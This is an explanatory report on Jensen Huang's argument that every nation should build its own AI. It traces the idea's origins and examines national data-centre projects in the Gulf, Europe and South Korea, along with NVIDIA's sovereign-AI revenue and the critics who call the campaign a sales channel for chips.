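# Jensen Huang's sovereign AI thesis: the argument that every nation should build its own AI

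## What does Jensen Huang say every country should own, and why?

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to produce artificial intelligence with infrastructure, data, models and staff under its own control. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the chips AI runs on. Since late 2023, Huang has told governments on several continents that every country, including developing ones, needs this ability. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, describes Huang and NVIDIA as both a primary driver and a primary beneficiary of the term's spread.

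Definitions of sovereign AI differ on how much control a country needs. NVIDIA defines it as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks (Lee, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, company blog, 2024). *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring independence from foreign platforms or corporations at every stage from data collection to deployment. For example, a country that fills a domestic data centre with imported American processors can meet NVIDIA's definition but not Dale's.

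### The parts of an AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, computers process an enormous quantity of text and adjust the parameters until the model predicts that text well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing for each answer but continues for as long as people use it. Fine-tuning an existing model is cheaper than training one from scratch. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose parameters are public, and anyone can download one and continue training it on a smaller body of text, such as a country's laws or newspapers.

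Training and inference both consist of huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time. The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed for drawing images, suits that work well. Dale put NVIDIA's share of the world market for AI GPUs at about 80% in 2025. NVIDIA designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, relying on machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

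Policy writers usually picture AI as a stack of layers. Energy is at the bottom, followed by chips, the data centres that house and connect them, data and models, and finally applications, such as a tax office's chatbot. The processing power supplied by the lower layers is called compute. A government can own one layer and import or rent another. It might keep its archives at home and train a model on rented machines abroad, or run a foreign model in its own data centre.

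NVIDIA calls a data centre that trains and runs models an "AI factory" and compares it to a power station. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) summarise the comparison in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. A power station turns water into electricity, and an AI factory full of NVIDIA chips turns data and energy into AI.

### From Bengaluru to Dubai

The idea predates Huang's advocacy. Yew and colleagues trace claims of data sovereignty to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada asserted rights over their own information against the federal government. They trace "Internet sovereignty" to a Chinese government white paper of 2010. Dale writes that sovereign AI gained prominence in European policy debate from about 2020. Companies were also selling under the label. In November 2023, the German start-up Aleph Alpha was promising to become Europe's leading provider of "sovereign generative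 AI applications", according to The Stack's *EU investors pump $500m into homegrown AI firm Aleph Alpha* (2023).

Huang's version took shape in India. In September 2023, according to NVIDIA's blog, he met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi. Biddappa's *NVIDIA Partners With India Giants to Advance AI* recounts how he ended the week at a press conference in Bengaluru, presenting new work with two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Tata. NVIDIA's press release (2023) said Reliance would help develop "India's own foundation large language model", trained on the country's many languages. That phrase already contains most of his later argument. "The country itself has sovereign needs," Huang told reporters, adding that national security would require India to improve its infrastructure whether or not it was profitable. The press release's phrase did not include the term "sovereign AI", but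 Financial Express used it in the headline *After IBM, Nvidia CEO pushes for sovereign AI infra in India* (2023).

As that headline indicates, Huang was following someone else. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had urged India to develop sovereign capability in AI infrastructure a week earlier. SiliconANGLE's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024) also quotes Krishna as saying he firmly believes every country should have some sovereign capability, including large language models.

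By 17 November 2023, Huang was using the term "sovereign AI" himself. He spoke by video that day to a Paris conference hosted by Scaleway, a French cloud company that had just brought a supercomputer with 1,016 NVIDIA chips into service. In NVIDIA's published account, he said AI was entering a second wave, partly because of a recognition that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Scaleway's *The Best quotes from ai-PULSE 2023* records him adding that this AI should reflect each country's language and culture. The Paris talk came four days before the NVIDIA earnings call to which Dale dates Huang's campaign. On that call, according to NVIDIA's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), finance chief Colette Kress told investors that sovereign AI was a multi-billion-dollar opportunity, and Huang guessed that almost every major country would end up with its own AI cloud.

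Huang took this message abroad over the following months. By February 2024 he had met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam within half a year, according to *NVIDIA CEO*, Caulfield's post about the Dubai speech on the company's blog. In an interview with Bloomberg Television in Canada, which the news site OODA Loop relayed, he made a comparison he would use again, calling data a country's natural resource and saying the country should have it refined for its own benefit.

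Huang made his best-known statement of the thesis on 12 February 2024, on stage at the World Governments Summit in Dubai with Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. Scaria's report for the business news site Zawya gives the fullest record of his reasoning. Huang said that a country's data codifies its culture, common sense and history, and that the country owns that data and must refine it into its own "national intelligence". "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said. Al Olama replied that the UAE fully agreed and was already building language models and assembling compute.

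Al Olama then asked what Huang would do as the leader of a developing nation. Huang said he would build infrastructure, which he called "not that costly" and "not that hard", and would begin by putting the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model. According to the Reuters report in BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024), he attributed governments' hesitation to certain interests, which he did not name, that were frightening people about AI so that others would do nothing and rely on them. He considered the fears overblown, since governments had regulated cars and aircraft successfully.

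### The argument in premises

Huang made his case in conversation and never had to put it in order. Set out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. A nation's data encodes its language, culture and history. This holds only as far as people have written those things down or recorded them. It matters for AI only if a model picks them up from local data and would otherwise miss them. The premise supports keeping good national data and training or fine-tuning a model on it. It gives no reason to prefer a computer in one place over a computer in another.

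2. The nation owns that data. In Scaria's record Huang passes from "you own your own data" to the country's owning it in the space of two sentences. The step requires that a state can hold a claim over material that citizens, publishers, hospitals and companies produced, some of whom have claims of their own. If it can, the premise supports national control over who uses the data and on what terms.

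3. The intelligence made from the data is a basic national resource. Huang has two comparisons for this. When he likens data to a raw material, the value lies in the refining, and the thing to own is the model. When he likens AI to a utility such as electricity, what counts is uninterrupted supply, and the thing to own is compute. Either way, AI has to become something that the whole economy draws on.

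4. Leaving its production to others is unacceptable. Here Huang takes it that foreign suppliers would serve the country badly, or could one day stop serving it, and that the harm would outweigh whatever the country saves by buying from them. The premise bears most directly on models. It reaches compute as well if renting a foreign company's data centre counts as letting other people do the work. In Dubai Huang applied it to the refining of data and not to the design of chips.

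5. Building it is neither very costly nor very hard. Neither Caulfield nor Scaria reports a price, so the claim depends on what a country sets out to build: a modest model for one language costs far less than a rival to the best models in the world. Huang's grounds were the rapid gains in computing efficiency and the fact that people can now instruct computers in ordinary language. In Scaria's record the "it" that is not that costly is the infrastructure, so the premise supports compute first and models by extension.

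Huang concludes that a country should build infrastructure and train its own language model. The points about culture and ownership support having its own data and models, but the case for owning compute has to rest on the comparison with utilities and on a broad reading of "other people". Huang does not include chipmaking among the things a country should own.

### The argument since 2024

Huang's later statements made the same argument but changed its emphasis. In Mumbai in October 2024, NVIDIA reported, he summed up the points about ownership and refining in terms of trade: "You should not export data to import intelligence." When he toured London, Paris and Berlin in June 2025, he emphasised compute. Dale reports that in London he called Britain's AI researchers the envy of the world, then criticised the country as the largest AI ecosystem without its own infrastructure. Britain had plenty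 of data in its language, so his complaint could only be about computing hardware. CTV News' *Nvidia's pitch for sovereign AI resonates with EU leaders* still describes the European pitch as based on the cultural argument that each region's language, knowledge and history differ, so each nation should develop and own its AI.

Huang's advice on models became easier to follow. In Paris, on the same tour, he recommended NVIDIA's Nemotron, a family of open models that developers can adapt to local needs, and NVIDIA quotes him promising answers in a country's own language, culture and "sensibility". *Jensen Huang Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he compared AI with electricity and roads, again urged every country to build its own, and said open models now made this feasible. The Week's *Why Nvidia CEO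 believes India must build its own AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a month later he told journalists AI need not be invented in India so long as Indians develop, fine-tune and keep improving it there. In Dubai he had spoken of a country's "own large language model", but by 2026 he accepted a foreign model with local training on top. This makes the claim about cost and difficulty more believable, but it also means that the country owns less of the result.

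In July 2026 NVIDIA turned the argument into a checklist. NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, which Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, reported on 7 July, names five ingredients of a national AI strategy:

- an "AI imperative", meaning that domestic AI is critical to growth, security, culture and innovation;
- a workforce with AI skills, and basic AI literacy in the wider population;
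- models trained and fine-tuned on local data, running on local infrastructure and subject only to local laws;
- an ecosystem of local investors, developers, scientists, businesses and public bodies;
- AI factories under local ownership, operation and governance.

The imperative is the conclusion of Huang's argument, though it is listed as one of its parts. Workers and investors hardly came up in the Dubai conversation. The most important addition is the phrase about local laws. A model on a server abroad may fall under another state's jurisdiction, whatever language it uses, so a country has a direct reason to own compute, which the appeal to culture did not provide.

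### The change of wording

The July post follows Lee's 2024 explainer almost section by section but never uses the word "sovereign". Lee's "sovereign AI clouds" and "sovereign foundation models" appear in the post as "AI clouds" and "foundation models".

NVIDIA also edited its account of the Dubai speech. The headline was "NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" in a copy stored in December 2025, but "Every Country Needs AI" in a copy stored on 22 August 2026. NVIDIA also removed "sovereign" from the line under the headline, and in the second paragraph it replaced "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country". The rest of that sentence still refers to a country's ownership of its data and of the intelligence it produces. Huang's quotations never contained the term and are identical in both copies, so the edit changed only the company's description of what he was talking about. NVIDIA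 has given no reason for the change.

NVIDIA kept using the term "sovereign AI". A technical post of 21 May 2026 on its *Sovereign AI* page describes telecom operators building "sovereign AI factories". An NVIDIA conference page still referred to the rise of sovereign AI on 1 August, and late that month the term was still in the blog post on Huang's Paris appearance and in another NVIDIA post surveying national projects. In September NVIDIA and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, launched a "sovereign" product for managing supply chains, which is sold to companies rather than nations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack*, points out that the buyer keeps control of its own data but not of the models, the software or the chips.

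NVIDIA's message widened in the same way in December 2026, when the company announced new open models at a conference in Washington. In *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, Martindale (2026) reports the company's advice as "own your own intelligence", which he takes to mean running models locally. He attributes the slogan to NVIDIA, not Huang, though it is close to what Huang told governments in Dubai. NVIDIA's press release presents the models as tools for enterprises and a way to advance American technology leadership.

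## Which national projects carry the sovereign AI label, and how large are they?

The largest projects under the sovereign AI label are in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each plan several gigawatts of data centres. South Korea has the largest single order of chips. French and British plans are smaller, and Britain's two best-known private projects have each lost the American company they depended on. Little of what the five countries announced in 2025 was running by late 2026.

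Announcements give a project's size as a number of GPUs or as electrical power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). A power figure may cover the computers alone or include their cooling, and GPU counts are often maximums planned for years ahead.

### United Arab Emirates

The Emirati and American governments presented their plan for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a first phase of 1 GW, with the Emirati AI company G42 leading a consortium of American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Under terms the partners announced that month, G42 builds the first phase, called Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

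The first phase costs $30 billion. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for access to NVIDIA's chips, whose export needs American approval, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

G42 planned to switch on the first 200 MW in 2026, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described this as expected. By then, six people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that the government was revising the project because of the war. Iranian attacks in March had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces had named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The sources said the first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the other 4 GW would probably be spread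 over several sites, some underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

The attacks weaken the utility argument for owning compute, since missiles can interrupt a domestic data centre too. Electricity is also a constraint. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, Zanon (2026) estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

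### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, in May 2025. NVIDIA announced that month that it would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips in a first phase, and that Humain's data centres could reach 500 MW within five years. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has since picked a contractor for the groundwork of a larger, 6 GW campus.

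By September 2026, Humain's running capacity included chips from NVIDIA's rival AMD. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the chips were serving customers and that a joint venture with AMD and Cisco would add up to 250 MW from 2027. In October, Humain announced up to 84 MW of new NVIDIA capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts that at about 27,000 GPUs, to be installed from the last quarter of 2026 into 2027.

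Much of the new capacity is for foreigners. Of the 84 MW, 50 MW will go to an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first customer for another Humain campus, at Neom on the Red Sea, is Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, as Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports. (A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips.)

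Humain's borrowing gives a better idea of its pace than its targets do. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loans with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, worth up to $667 million in total. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), $293 million buys GPUs for about 25 MW, and $373 million pays for grid connections that could serve 1 GW, forty times as much.

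### France

The French project belongs to Mistral, a private company that develops its own large language models. In February 2025 it announced a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, which the French firm Eclairion would build. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip the site with 13,800 GB300 chips, bringing its installed computing power to 44 MW. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) lists seven lenders, mostly French, including the public investment bank Bpifrance. It is unconfirmed whether the chips are running yet.

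Mistral wants up to 1 GW of computing capacity across Europe by 2030 and is already selling it, although almost none of it exists (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). Customers commit for around five years with no early exit. One of the five main buyers, Caisse des Dépôts, is a French state institution. Another, the chip-machine maker ASML, had already invested in Mistral, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected buyer would be.

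La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also agreed to use part of Mistral's European GPU capacity, in a deal worth several billion dollars. Laurent relays a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack, the developer of a $10 billion AI site in France's Somme department, dropped out of the project to focus on the United States.

### United Kingdom

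Britain announced its largest projects around Trump's state visit in September 2025, including Stargate UK, a partnership between OpenAI, NVIDIA and the British data-centre company Nscale. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI committed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later, meaning it would consider renting them. OpenAI halted the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation (The Independent, *OpenAI says energy costs and regulation hold back major UK investment*, 2026). A Guardian investigation later found that OpenAI had apparently never visited the main site (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026).

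Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called Nscale's data centre project at Loughton, near London, the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre". It was to house 23,040 GB300 chips, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). Microsoft was to rent the capacity but pulled out in October 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) cites British media reports that the site would get no grid power until the 2030s. Nscale says it remains committed and is looking for other sources of electricity.

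Britain's public supercomputers are smaller, but researchers already use them. The University of Bristol opened Isambard-AI in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips and £225 million of government money. Cambridge has an older public machine, Dawn, which began with 1,024 Intel GPUs.

### South Korea

In October 2025, when Huang met President Lee Jae-myung at a summit in Gyeongju, NVIDIA announced that it would supply South Korea with about 260,000 GPUs. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) reports that 50,000 each are for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group, and 60,000 are for Naver Cloud, part of the country's leading search company. About four-fifths of the GPUs are therefore for private firms, several of which want them for their own factories and products.

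By 9 November 2026 the South Korean government had 10,000 GPUs in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). It expects the rest of its share by early 2027. It is unclear how many GPUs the companies have received.

Huang had resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive by 13 November 2026, when South Korea's science minister said NVIDIA had confirmed it would still supply the GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). Industry observers told Nam that some of the company's other commitments may have rested on Huang's spoken assurances.

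### Five other countries

Germany's main project is a €1 billion data centre in Munich, announced by Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA in November 2025, with up to 10,000 GPUs for industry. India approved a national AI mission of about $1.25 billion in March 2024, part of which subsidises GPU time for start-ups and researchers. Since 2023, Japan's economy ministry has subsidised domestic cloud companies, including Sakura Internet and SoftBank, to install AI chips. Denmark opened Gefion, a supercomputer with 1,528 NVIDIA GPUs, in October 2024. The Novo Nordisk Foundation paid for most of it, and Huang attended the opening. Canada launched a C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, split between public machines, private data centres and help for companies that need computing time.

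### Who controls what

The table puts the same questions to the five main cases.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | France | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW, of which 1 GW in the first phase | 6 GW campus, among others | 44 MW near Paris; up to 1 GW across Europe by 2030 | Up to 31,000 GPUs (Stargate UK); 23,040 (Loughton) | About 260,000 GPUs |
| Running by late 2026 | First 200 MW still pending in late October | Some AMD capacity | Unconfirmed | Public supercomputers; neither private project | 10,000 government GPUs; companies' share unclear |
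| Who pays | G42 and American partners | Mostly the state, through Humain and public loans | Mistral, with bank loans | Private companies; the state for public machines | The government and four companies |
| Who owns the site | G42, as builder | Humain | Eclairion built it; owner unconfirmed | Nscale (Loughton); universities | Korean companies |
| Who operates it | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain, partly with AMD and Cisco | Mistral | Nscale (Loughton); universities | Korean companies |
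| Whose chips | NVIDIA | NVIDIA and AMD | NVIDIA | NVIDIA; Intel at Cambridge | NVIDIA |
| Whose models | Chiefly OpenAI's | Humain's Arabic models and customers' own | Mistral's and customers' own | OpenAI's (planned); researchers' own | Mainly Korean developers' |
| Who may use it | Emirati agencies and firms; foreign buyers of AI services | Saudi firms; Nebius; an American customer | Mistral's customers, including Microsoft | Microsoft, until it left Loughton; researchers | Korean researchers, start-ups and the four companies |

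Every project runs on American chips, but the label covers very different arrangements. France and South Korea come closest to what Huang described in Dubai, because local companies train their own models on machines they control. Stargate UAE's hardware will be in the UAE, but American companies will run it, so the project is a doubtful case of sovereign AI even under NVIDIA's definition.

American companies are also customers of projects in Saudi Arabia and France, and were in Britain until October. Their demand makes a large site easier to finance, since a small country may not have enough of its own. But they also use capacity that the country might have wanted, and when they leave, as Microsoft did at Loughton, the builder has to find another customer.

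### What 13,800 chips amount to

Mistral's site near Paris can be used to estimate how much power and money these figures represent, because its chip count and loan size are known. The other inputs to the estimate are assumptions.

1. NVIDIA rates each GB300 GPU at about 1.4 kilowatts. At full load, 13,800 of them draw 19 MW.
2. Processors, networking and storage might add 0.6 kilowatts per GPU, which brings the computers to about 28 MW.
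3. If cooling and electrical losses add another fifth, the chips need 33 MW from the grid.
4. If the $830 million covers the whole purchase, including servers and networking, each GPU costs about $60,000.
5. Humain has put a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh out to tender at an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). If that excludes the chips and French building costs are similar, a 44 MW site costs about $440 million to build.

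The total for Mistral's site is about $1.3 billion. The power estimate may be low, since Humain's 84 MW for 27,000 GPUs is 3.1 kilowatts each, and at that rate Mistral's chips would need 43 of the site's 44 MW. The chip price may also be too high. 新浪网's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU 与三星电子、SK集团等巨头合作AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, values South Korea's 260,000 GPUs at up to 14 trillion won. At 1,400 won to the dollar, that is about $38,000 each, which would reduce the cost of Mistral's chips to $530 million. Still, the total works out at $29 million per megawatt, close to the $30 million per megawatt for Stargate UAE, which is priced at $30 billion for 1 GW.

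OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is among the largest in the United States. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, a 2025 newsletter article, gives its planned size as 1.2 GW in eight data centres, two of which were already running. That is 27 times the power of Mistral's French site. Filling the campus at Mistral's ratio of chips to power would take about 376,000 GPUs and cost about $23 billion at Mistral's price.

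Huang's "not that costly" claim looks doubtful at this scale. A site like Mistral's costs more than a billion dollars and has less than 4% of the power planned for Abilene. It can still train useful models and serve many users, but it is not enough for a country to match the leading American companies.

### Did Huang's advocacy cause the projects?

It is harder to tell whether Huang spurred these projects than to measure their size. Start dates can rule out his campaign as the origin of programmes that began before it, but they cannot show that it prompted later ones, which may have had other causes.

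Several programmes predate Huang's promotion of sovereign AI. The British government chose Bristol to host its AI supercomputer in September 2023, two months before Huang took up the term "sovereign AI", and Japan's subsidies had started that summer. The UAE was also working on models and compute before Huang spoke in Dubai. Mistral announced its site near Paris four months before Huang's European tour of June 2025, although he had been making his case to French audiences since 2023. South Korea funded the 10,000 GPUs its government has in use through a 2025 supplementary budget. Parliament had passed that year's supplementary budgets by July, months before Huang met the president.

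Huang's influence is easiest to see in South Korea's larger order. NVIDIA announced it around the time of that meeting, and The Business Times' *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants* (2026) reports that he was in the country again in June 2026 when the company signed further agreements with SK Group and others. The observers' worry about his spoken assurances also suggests that he mattered personally. But South Korea had already decided to buy GPUs, so Huang seems more likely to have enlarged the programme and secured it for NVIDIA than to have started it.

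American diplomacy is at least as good an explanation for three of the five projects. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Britain all announced their big projects around visits by Trump. The Emirati campus rests on an agreement between governments that includes concessions on China no chip company could have asked for. 凤凰网's *英国"星际之门"项目被曝为"空头支票"，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026) summarises the account of the Guardian's sources, who said the British government had hurriedly brought Nscale and OpenAI together for Stargate UK before the visit because it needed a major announcement. The project also came three months after Huang's complaint in London, which may have prompted it. The government advertised £30 billion in "potential" investment, of which £20 billion was hypothetical.

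Besides Huang's speeches, NVIDIA could influence these projects through its investment in Nscale and its decisions about which buyers get scarce chips first. Either could have shaped a project even where ministers ignored the argument about culture and data. Only the governments' internal papers could show how much that argument affected their decisions.

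## Is it sound advice for a country or a way to sell chips?

Huang's advice is partly sound, and it also sells chips. NVIDIA earns tens of billions of dollars a year from the kind of projects he recommends, and a country that follows his advice still depends on American chips. But a country that owns some compute gains legal control over its data, and no foreign cloud company can suddenly cut off its access. The weakest part of the advice is that a nation should train its own language model from scratch, since adapting an existing one usually produces a more capable model for less money.

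### What NVIDIA earns

New Kerala's *NVIDIA CEO: AI Compute Now Drives National Power and Revenue Growth* quotes NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, telling investors that the "sovereign AI business" had more than tripled to over $30 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. NVIDIA's total revenue that year was $215.9 billion, the sum of the quarterly figures in Fortune (2026). Kress's remarks imply sovereign AI revenue of roughly $10 billion in fiscal 2025 and about zero in fiscal 2024, since she said in May 2024 that the business had grown from nothing the year before.

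| Fiscal year | Sovereign AI revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Close to zero | $60.9 billion | Close to zero |
| 2025 | About $10 billion (implied) | $130.5 billion | About 8% |
| 2026 | Over $30 billion | $215.9 billion | About 14% |

On these figures, sovereign AI supplied nearly a quarter of NVIDIA's growth in fiscal 2026. The company has since grown much larger, reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026 alone. To keep a 14% share of revenue over the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, sovereign sales would have had to reach about $41 billion.

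NVIDIA also has a strategic reason to want these customers. Its largest buyers, the big American cloud companies, are designing their own chips. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret NVIDIA's partnerships with governments and telecom operators as a way to depend less on those companies.

Outsiders cannot check the $30 billion figure. NVIDIA's headline results list data-centre revenue separately but not sovereign revenue, and the company has not published how it decides which sales count as sovereign. Kress named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources, but not the Gulf states or South Korea. The Netherlands is home to the neocloud Nebius, which has customers in many countries. If NVIDIA counts Nebius's orders as sovereign, the total includes machines that serve foreign companies.

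### What the 92% figure counts

In August 2026, news outlets reported that NVIDIA powers 92% of sovereign AI models. The figure comes from the market-research firm Counterpoint Research, which published its *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* on 5 August. Its analyst Marc Einstein wrote an accompanying notice, *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index*. The firm examined more than 80 countries outside the United States and China. About 55 had developed language models, according to a news story on the broker Webull's site.

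Counterpoint then identified which companies' chips were used to train or run more than 170 of those models. NVIDIA had a 92.4% share, AMD had 4.1%, and Cerebras, another American chip company, had 1.7%, according to 박 (2026), *"세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속"…한국은 예외?*.

The study therefore counts models rather than chips or money. A small model that a university adapted on rented GPUs counts as much as one that a telecom company trained on its own cluster. The share is also weak evidence of the effect of Huang's campaign, because NVIDIA already dominated the market for AI GPUs.

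The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that tracks government-backed projects, gives a lower figure. Its paper *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds NVIDIA GPUs in 45% of infrastructure projects. That is best treated as a minimum because some projects, such as a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research, have not disclosed their chips.

### The charge against Huang

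ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, argues that Huang is selling GPUs to taxpayers and presenting the purchase as sovereignty. It writes, "This is not a conspiracy. It is a sales channel." Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race* calls the wider practice "sovereignty as a service" and gives NVIDIA as its first example.

Huang's advice looks most like a way to sell chips in its omission of chip design, the one layer where NVIDIA dominates. The advice also increases demand for GPUs, because fifty countries that each train a model need more of them than fifty countries that share one.

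Government spending has followed the same pattern. Huang's cultural argument is about data, yet only 9% of the 184 projects in the CNAS index involve data, while 59% involve infrastructure. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that infrastructure's share of new projects rose to 80% in the first half of 2026. Salesmanship may not be the only cause, since a government can order a data centre from a supplier but has to negotiate with publishers, hospitals and broadcasters to build a national archive for training AI.

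Other vendors' advice serves their own interests just as much. Scale AI, which sells AI services to governments, says that infrastructure companies recommend national compute and cloud companies recommend local data centres. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, argues that most countries cannot achieve real independence in models and should adapt OpenAI's instead.

Huang would probably tell countries to buy GPUs whether or not they needed them, so his advice is poor evidence that they do. But it could still be good advice, even though he benefits from it. ABI Research, a technology-research firm, called his campaign a "market-making tour" but concluded that sovereign AI had merit, because countries need more computing capacity and local sites help them control their data.

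### Does buying NVIDIA systems reduce dependence?

That depends on what a country wants to control. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break "compute sovereignty" into three questions:

1. How much AI compute is on the country's territory?
2. What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
3. What is the nationality of the companies that supply the chips?

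ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a census of nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. It found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, and they were in only 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had chips suited to training. Most countries therefore have no AI compute from a major cloud provider on their soil, though the census does not cover public supercomputers such as Britain's Isambard-AI.

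A country can have its own company run an AI site and still depend on foreign chips, as France does with Mistral's site, which uses American chips.

The best independent support for Huang's advice is that American law reaches data abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even from servers in other countries. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds that this risk is pushing middle powers towards domestic compute and open models. The Act applies to whoever holds the data, and selling a chip does not give NVIDIA access to what a customer later stores or processes. A French company running NVIDIA hardware in France therefore offers protection that an American cloud company in the same town does not. That protection depends on who owns and runs the data centre, not just on where it is.

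**Security of supply.** CNAS objects that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one part of the American technology industry to another. That is correct, but a cloud company can suspend a service immediately, whereas machines already in place keep running if NVIDIA or the American government refuses the next shipment of chips. Hawkins and colleagues likewise conclude that attracting data centres can make supply more secure, though they consume energy, water and land.

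The protection weakens with time. In November 2026, eight months after Mistral took out a loan to buy NVIDIA systems, NVIDIA announced that the next generation, Vera Rubin, had shipped. Mistral's chips will still work, but a country that wants to keep pace has to buy from NVIDIA again every few years.

Software makes it hard for a country to switch from NVIDIA to another chipmaker. Most AI developers write for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that moving to AMD or Intel could require extensive rewriting. Their institute at Stanford has received money from NVIDIA, so this criticism goes against a funder's interests. ABI Research also expects rivals' less mature software to keep them from displacing NVIDIA soon. A country that did switch to AMD or Cerebras would still depend on an American supplier. South Korea has gone a little further toward a domestic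 supply, since SK Telecom is working with a Korean chip company, Rebellions, on chips for running models.

NVIDIA's answer concerns models more than hardware. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) says organisations can customise the company's open models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. This reduces dependence on companies such as OpenAI, but not on NVIDIA.

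**Bargaining power.** A country that builds everything around one supplier has little leverage over it. Supporters reply that buyers have assets of their own. Chatham House points to cheap energy in the Gulf and to the cool climates of Sweden, Canada and Finland, which reduce the power needed for cooling. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues more generally that a government with no compute to fall back on cannot enforce its AI rules, because the company that controls the machines can ignore those rules when it matters most. This argument supports keeping a modest reserve, but it doesn't justify a campus of several gigawatts.

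**Local skills.** NVIDIA's checklist for governments includes a skilled workforce, but critics can fairly object that training engineers only on NVIDIA's tools deepens a country's dependence on the company. But Meinhardt and colleagues find that many sovereignty initiatives give local developers their first real access to GPUs. Providing that access need not cost much. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared computing and hopes to serve 300 researchers and other users across at least five institutions by the third year.

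### Can a national budget produce a competitive model?

A country that builds its own AI can get a useful model, but so far no country outside the United States and China has built one that matches the leading models. CNAS finds that every national model in its index that was trained from scratch lags far behind the most capable systems. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

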